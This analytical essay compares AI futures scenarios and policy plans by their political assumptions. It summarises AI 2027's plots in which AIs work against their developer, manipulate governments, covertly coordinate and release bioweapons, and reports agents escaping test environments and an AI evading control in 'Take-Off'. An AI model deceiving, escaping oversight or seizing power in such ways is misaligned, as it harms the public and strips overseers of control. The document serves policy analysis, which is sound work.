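The Commerce Department's 2026 export controls on Anthropic showed that the US executive branch can restrict a leading AI company without waiting for a new law, but not that officials can judge danger well. The AI Futures Project complains that when the government restricts a model this way, the public can't see how it decided or whether rival models were just as dangerous. An export control also governs who may receive a model, so it doesn't by itself stop the company from training a stronger one. Controls can also be hard to keep in place. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the government to remove controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying data centers.

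On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord shows that the White House can quickly get rival companies to make joint promises, but not that it can enforce them. The companies will choose their own auditors and have to hire them before the minimum standards are due.

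The European Commission has the legal powers that a voluntary accord lacks. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems. Anthropic had disclosed the first of its incidents on July 30. A gap of about four months is normal for a careful regulator, but would be far too slow for the breakdown Davidson describes. The Commission's authority is also uncertain, because some lawyers argue that the law exempts this kind of testing as research.

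The talks between Trump and Xi are the closest governments have come to the agreement in Plan A. In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

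So the two governments can talk at the highest level and open an emergency line, but they haven't yet shown that they can write an obligation that either could check. The principle of human control is a difficult place to start. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that even for nuclear weapons, the principle has no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to account. Compliance would also be harder to check than a count of chips, because inspectors can't easily tell whether an officer thought about a computer's advice or just approved it. The principle could also conflict with a remedy Davidson suggests for hesitant leaders, which is to let reliable AI systems destroy a cheater's data centers without human approval.

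### The mistake of expecting governments to do nothing

None of this justifies assuming that governments will stay passive. Mowshowitz compares confident dismissals of Plan A to predictions about government policy made in January 2020. Few people then expected a Republican president to sign large increases in unemployment benefits, or governments to order most people to stay at home, but both happened within three months. He adds that the US government's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

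*AI 2040* may underestimate the US government in the scenario's early years. Almost nothing important happens domestically before the deal with China, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make an international agreement more likely. He also partly accepts Ngo's criticism that the group's work reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. The group used that language because it thought policymakers in Washington already saw AI that way. Mowshowitz defends the choice and expects that most readers would find a scenario without the rivalry unrealistic.

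The examples suggest that fear helps governments with some tasks more than others. Frightened governments can quickly spend money, close businesses and claim new powers, as they did in 1942 and 2020. They have more trouble quickly training inspectors, producing reliable equipment or earning a rival's trust. And a government that acts may not do what a safety researcher would want. It might take over one company to get its best model for the military, or restrict another because the president dislikes it.

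A forecaster can allow for this by estimating each task separately. Suppose a company's AI causes a serious accident in 2028. A forecaster might reasonably give a 50% chance that the US government will block the company's next release within a month, and a 5% chance that American and Chinese inspectors will be working in each other's data centers within three years. A single estimate of whether "the government steps in" would hide this difference.

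## Do scenarios from outside the AI field imagine different politics?

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* come from the same small American group, and in both, the outcome depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. A British civil servant or an African diplomat might imagine different rivals and endings. But many writers outside the AI companies also expect AI to advance more slowly, which would give governments more time regardless of the writers' political assumptions. A fair comparison therefore has to separate differences over politics from differences over technology.

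### The committee in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has two endings, which split at a single vote. In the story's October 2027, ten company leaders and government officials decide whether OpenBrain should keep using a model that seems to be working against it. In one ending they vote 6–4 to continue and nearly everyone dies in 2030, while in the other they vote 6–4 to slow down and a golden age follows. Switching two votes would change the outcome. Public anger contributes to the slower ending, but Congress can only issue subpoenas, and European leaders' summits demanding a pause have no visible effect.

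In the first ending, China's leader, frightened by what Chinese safety researchers have told him, offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause, and most Americans support talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees. The race therefore continues because of an assumption about how a US president would respond, and a reader who thinks a president would accept the deal can dispute that specific scene.

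The AIs then become trusted advisers to both governments, and each persuades its own side that the other is building terrifying weapons. A peace deal in 2029 hands both countries' computers to a new AI, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the earlier AIs. Politicians keep their titles but no longer decide anything, much like the king in Kulveit's example. Consensus-1 eventually releases its biological weapons.

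In the slower ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. According to a note, this works because the companies' leaders cooperate instead of suing, in exchange for a place in the new organization. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Changing the AI's rules requires the full committee's approval, and every member can read every other member's conversations with it. These rules protect the members from one another, but nobody outside the committee has similar protection.

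Although the committee could choose the winner of the 2028 presidential election, it gives both main parties the same help, partly out of principle and partly because a member might tell the public if it didn't. But it also releases a public version of the AI with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The vice president, who was trailing badly in March, wins easily. His opponent had argued that Congress should control the AI, while the vice president said Congress would be too slow.

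China's AI privately tells the American AI that it has no loyalty to China, and the two agree to divide the resources of space. When protests break out in China around 2030, the country's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress them. A bloodless coup removes the government, democratic elections follow, and countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control. Other regions have little influence. Europe wants its own AI but can't build a good enough one, while the Middle East, Africa and South America watch "their growing irrelevance in global affairs".

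*AI 2027* says this ending is not a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project's takeaways warn that any group with total control of superintelligence could seize total power. A footnote compares the committee to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", rulers who decide what later generations will be like. Still, *AI 2027* presents this as the more hopeful ending, and the fall of the Chinese government is part of the good news. A Chinese official could reasonably read this ending as evidence that an American lead in AI threatens the survival of the Chinese state.

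### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the outcome that such an official would fear. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces with technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because AI would do decades of military research in that time.

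He especially fears that obedient robot soldiers and police would let a dictator rule forever. He supports democracy mainly because he doesn't know what the right values are and thinks societies need ways to find and correct their mistakes.

Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because falling a few months behind could mean staying behind permanently, so each side would be too tempted to break the agreement. He would rather have an alliance of democracies get well ahead and use part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. The alliance could then offer other countries peaceful uses of AI in return for accepting its rules, as the United States did with nuclear technology.

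The premise that makes a treaty unstable also makes this plan dangerous. If Beijing believes that a few months' delay means permanent defeat, it has a strong reason to attack American data centers before the lead becomes decisive. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, China considers war for this reason. An elected president could also use obedient robots to stay in office. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find such power hard to resist, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition will be strong enough.

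Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips and gain military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei saw no strong reason to believe AI would favor democracy by itself, so he wanted democracies to ensure it did. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he still names the Chinese Communist Party as the main danger, but adds that democratic governments and AI companies might also use AI to seize power. He wants to prohibit some uses even for democracies, including mass surveillance of their own citizens. This answers part of the objection to Aschenbrenner, but it relies on governments to keep to these limits while they are trying to win.

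### Two sets written for officials

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Combining two extremes of each gave 32 possible scenarios. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the set it published in June 2026, the office made job losses a separate sixth uncertainty, scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 and rewrote the scenario narratives.

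Progress slows in two of the new scenarios. In "Slow Burn", people distrust AI and companies give it little freedom. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Medium-sized countries depend less on the United States, but China becomes the main supplier outside America and Europe, and criminals gain dangerous tools.

Two other scenarios assume steady progress. In "Augmented Growth", serious accidents lead allied countries to agree on safety standards, and people stay in charge of most work. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies control nearly the whole market, and unemployment in Britain rises to recession levels. AI surpasses experts at almost everything only in the fifth scenario, "Take-Off".

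The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that writes mainly for European policymakers, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States, the EU and China, had agreed to restrict the most powerful models. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG's researchers discarded the combinations they considered implausible or less useful, grouped the rest, and published five scenarios with two endings each.

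CFG discarded some futures partly on political grounds. It left out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a top security issue until AI could speed up its own development. But governments also act on what they expect. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, when AI could do very little research. CFG also paired powerful open models with large-scale misuse. Its researchers thought open models without misuse were plausible but less relevant to policy.

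Expert review changed at least one political premise. The first draft of CFG's "Arms Race" scenario assumed that state-backed competition would lead to war. Some reviewers thought countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so the final version includes both endings.

CFG's *The future of AI* also includes "Plateau", a kind of future missing from Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*. Good training data runs short, investors lose interest and talk of an AI arms race fades, though the trade war between the United States and China continues. European governments invest billions, and one country's leading AI company almost catches up with the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. In the ending "A bright winter", cheap, modest AI becomes an ordinary tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open model, and hackers use the unrestricted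 versions to attack businesses and local governments. The EU then creates a cyber police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open release of large models.

No European company had come close to catching up by the end of 2025, and AI progress hasn't stalled. The Government Office for Science cites METR tests in which the length of programming tasks that AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. "Plateau" is therefore a poor guide to 2027, although its idea that Europe might act when American investors retreat doesn't depend on AI staying weak.

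### *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a single future in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to develop products from it, and people and organizations have to change how they work, which is especially slow where mistakes can kill someone.

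If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, regulators can deal with it one industry at a time, and a careless company may lose customers or its license before it can do worldwide damage. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. They want to strengthen many defenses, and they oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted organizations because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a single line of defense.

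They don't assume that politics will go well. They name inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy among the dangers. But they explicitly leave out military AI, the area where Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* expect ordinary regulation to fail. Even if hospitals take 20 years to adopt AI, a ministry that regulates medical software may have no power over a secret weapons program.

### Accounts from China and Africa

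*AI 2041* (2021), by Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan, is a Chinese example of scenario writing. Lee once ran Google's Chinese business and has since founded an AI company, so he is an insider too. The book contains ten stories set in different parts of the world, each followed by Lee's explanation of the technology. In one, a family in Mumbai buys insurance from a company whose AI raises their premiums as their daughter grows close to a boy from a disadvantaged background. The AI has learned caste discrimination from data, though nobody intended it to. Another story is about political deepfakes in Lagos. In the book's future, states, companies and families still exist, and nobody wins a race to superintelligence.

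China's government describes the future it wants in policy plans. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" policy that aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also calls for an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The plan assumes that the state can direct this change and that the Communist Party will still be in charge. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a global organization for AI cooperation and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolize the technology. These are public statements with a diplomatic purpose, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately expect.

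The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its member states endorsed in 2024, is also a plan. For 2025 to 2030, it proposes building up African data, computing power and skills, and using AI in areas such as farming, health and education. It treats dependence on foreign technology, and systems trained on data that don't represent Africans, as serious risks. Its most doubtful premise is that states have the capacity to carry it out, since 55 countries would have to coordinate and many lack reliable electricity. But African governments make decisions in it, whereas in the slower ending of *AI 2027* poor countries receive foreign aid and a basic income.

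### The futures side by side

The table codes a scenario by the situation at its end, and an essay or plan by the future its author expects or hopes for. Elections and courts get a "yes" if the text shows them working or its author clearly expects them to be, and property gets a "yes" if owners still profit from what they own. A country counts as acting for itself if its government makes a choice that changes what happens next, so a summit with no effect doesn't count. A dash means the text doesn't settle the matter, and a question mark means another reader could reasonably disagree with the coding.

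| Future | Who competes | Who can compel whom | Elections / courts / property | Who rules at the end | Who acts for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | US and China | President directs companies, then AI manipulates both governments | No / no / no | Misaligned AI | US and China, until AI controls them |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | US and China | Committee directs the AI, and the US dominates others | Yes? / – / yes | Committee, through a US-led world government? | US, and China until about 2030 |
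| Aschenbrenner | Democracies and autocracies | US-led alliance sets rules for the world | Yes / – / – | US-led alliance | US, its allies and China |
| Amodei | Democracies and autocracies | Coalition pressures and rewards others | Yes / yes / – | Coalition of democracies? | Coalition members and China |
| Slow Burn (UK) | US and China, mostly over products | Governments restrict trade | Yes / yes? / yes | Existing governments | US and China |
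| Open Frontier (UK) | Many companies, two blocs | China pressures countries that use its AI | – / yes? / yes | Existing governments | US, China and some medium-sized countries? |
| Augmented Growth (UK) | US companies, rival states | US government influences companies | – / yes? / yes | Existing governments | US, EU and other allies |
| Transformation Economy (UK) | Mainly two US companies | US government influences companies, and others depend on them | Yes? / yes? / yes | Existing governments | US |
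| Take-Off (UK) | US and China | US partnership controls access to AI | – / – / yes | US partnership, or its AI? | US and China |
| A bright winter (CFG) | Many companies | Nobody dominates | – / – / yes | Existing governments | US, China and Europe |
| Decentralised mayhem (CFG) | AI companies, hackers and defenders | Governments ban open release | Yes / – / yes | Existing governments | US, China and EU |
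| Narayanan and Kapoor | Companies | Regulators, industry by industry | Yes? / yes / yes | Existing governments | – |
| AI Plus (China) | – | State directs companies | – / – / – | Communist Party? | China |
| African Union | – | Member states, through new laws? | – / – / – | Existing governments | African states |

The slowdown ending gets only a doubtful "yes" for elections because, although Americans still vote, an unelected committee controls the AI that shapes what they hear. In "Take-Off", the American partnership is formally in charge, but its AI has already gained control of critical systems. The main story stops in 2030, and whether anyone still controls the AI depends on what happens after that.

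Courts are nearly absent from all the scenarios. Several outsiders mention legal limits on how companies use AI, but no scenario in the table shows a judge stopping a company or a president, as the Supreme Court did when it ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The outsiders may therefore be overlooking courts, as the AI Futures Project may be, although a scenario only a few pages long has to leave out a lot.

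### How an author's aim decides what counts as a threat

These scenarios could all agree that American companies will make most of the money from AI and still disagree about whether that is a problem. The Government Office for Science treats it as one, because British workers could lose their jobs while the profits go abroad. CFG similarly warns that American control over chips and data centers could threaten the EU's independence. *AI 2027* follows American control as far as a world government, and its main concern is which Americans are in control.

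Authors with different aims also see American restrictions on chip exports differently, though they could all be right about the facts. Amodei supports the restrictions because he wants democracies to stay ahead. In *AI 2027*, they help explain why China falls behind and considers attacking Taiwan. Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back, and British officials worry about disruption to the chip supply.

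Writers' aims can also lead them to neglect a threat. Aschenbrenner wants to show that democracies must win, so he spends much more space on what a Chinese dictator might do with superintelligence than on what an American president might. The British office wrote for civil servants who would add their own policies, so it says almost nothing about a British government misusing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want to discourage drastic restrictions, and they set aside military AI, which is the strongest case for such restrictions.

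### Slower AI or different politics?

The best way to separate technology from politics is to compare scenarios in which AI is about equally powerful. The British scenario "Take-Off" has much the same technology as *AI 2027*, and much the same politics. The United States merges its leading companies into a partnership with the government, China nationalizes its AI industry, and a leaked memo warns that the best American model is evading control. Some of the wording is also similar. "Take-Off" warns that a small lead could "render an adversary blind and defenceless", while officials in *AI 2027* fear a lead that could "render an opponent blind and defenseless". "Take-Off" doesn't list *AI 2027* among its references, but it probably drew on it or on a shared source, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

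The people overlap as well. CFG excluded anyone working in the AI industry from its expert group, but it consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power to set upper limits on its own estimates, and took ideas from *What 2026 looks like*. The British office's 16 outside advisers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Two others, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, also advised CFG. Consulting specialists is sensible, but it makes these sets of scenarios less independent than readers might assume from their different publishers.

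The next table sorts the scenarios by how fast AI progresses and whether governments reach a major agreement on AI before anyone builds superintelligence.

| AI progress | Rivalry without a major agreement | Major agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, A bright winter | Decentralised mayhem? |
| Steady | Transformation Economy | Augmented Growth |
| Very fast | *AI 2027*, Take-Off | CFG's "Diplomacy", *AI 2040* |

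Insiders and outsiders each disagree among themselves about whether countries will cooperate, and which group a scenario comes from explains little of that disagreement. Countries may remain rivals even if AI progresses slowly. In "Open Frontier", the world splits into American and Chinese blocs, and conflict in East Asia is one reason that AI slows down. Countries may also reach an agreement after fast progress. In CFG's "Diplomacy", rapid progress leads to a major accident that slows AI development, and the two endings differ over whether the restraint lasts. The AI Futures Project's first scenario had no early agreement, but its *AI 2040* imagines a long one.

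"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" are the most useful pair, because the British office gives AI the same capability score in both. In the text, cooperation scores 5 in the first, where allies agree on standards, and 1 in the second, where Britain depends on American technology and has little bargaining power. Readers can use the pair to test a policy against different politics without also having to decide how fast AI will improve.

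Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen over *AI 2027* is much more about technology. In a joint article in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived and spread soon. Both wanted governments to get better at tracking what AI companies do. Much of their political disagreement would therefore disappear if they agreed on when to expect strong AGI.

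Scenarios from outside the field differ more clearly in which countries matter, though even this difference shrinks when AI advances quickly. Europe has real influence in "A bright winter" and "Augmented Growth", but "Take-Off", from a British report, says that medium-sized countries, including Britain, can't compete. Yet the same report notes that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, and that the machines that print them come from the Netherlands. In another version of "Take-Off", with the same AI but quite different politics, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could stop deliveries until the two superpowers accepted inspections. The United States might force them to resume, or China might invade Taiwan, but a scenario would have to show how that happened.
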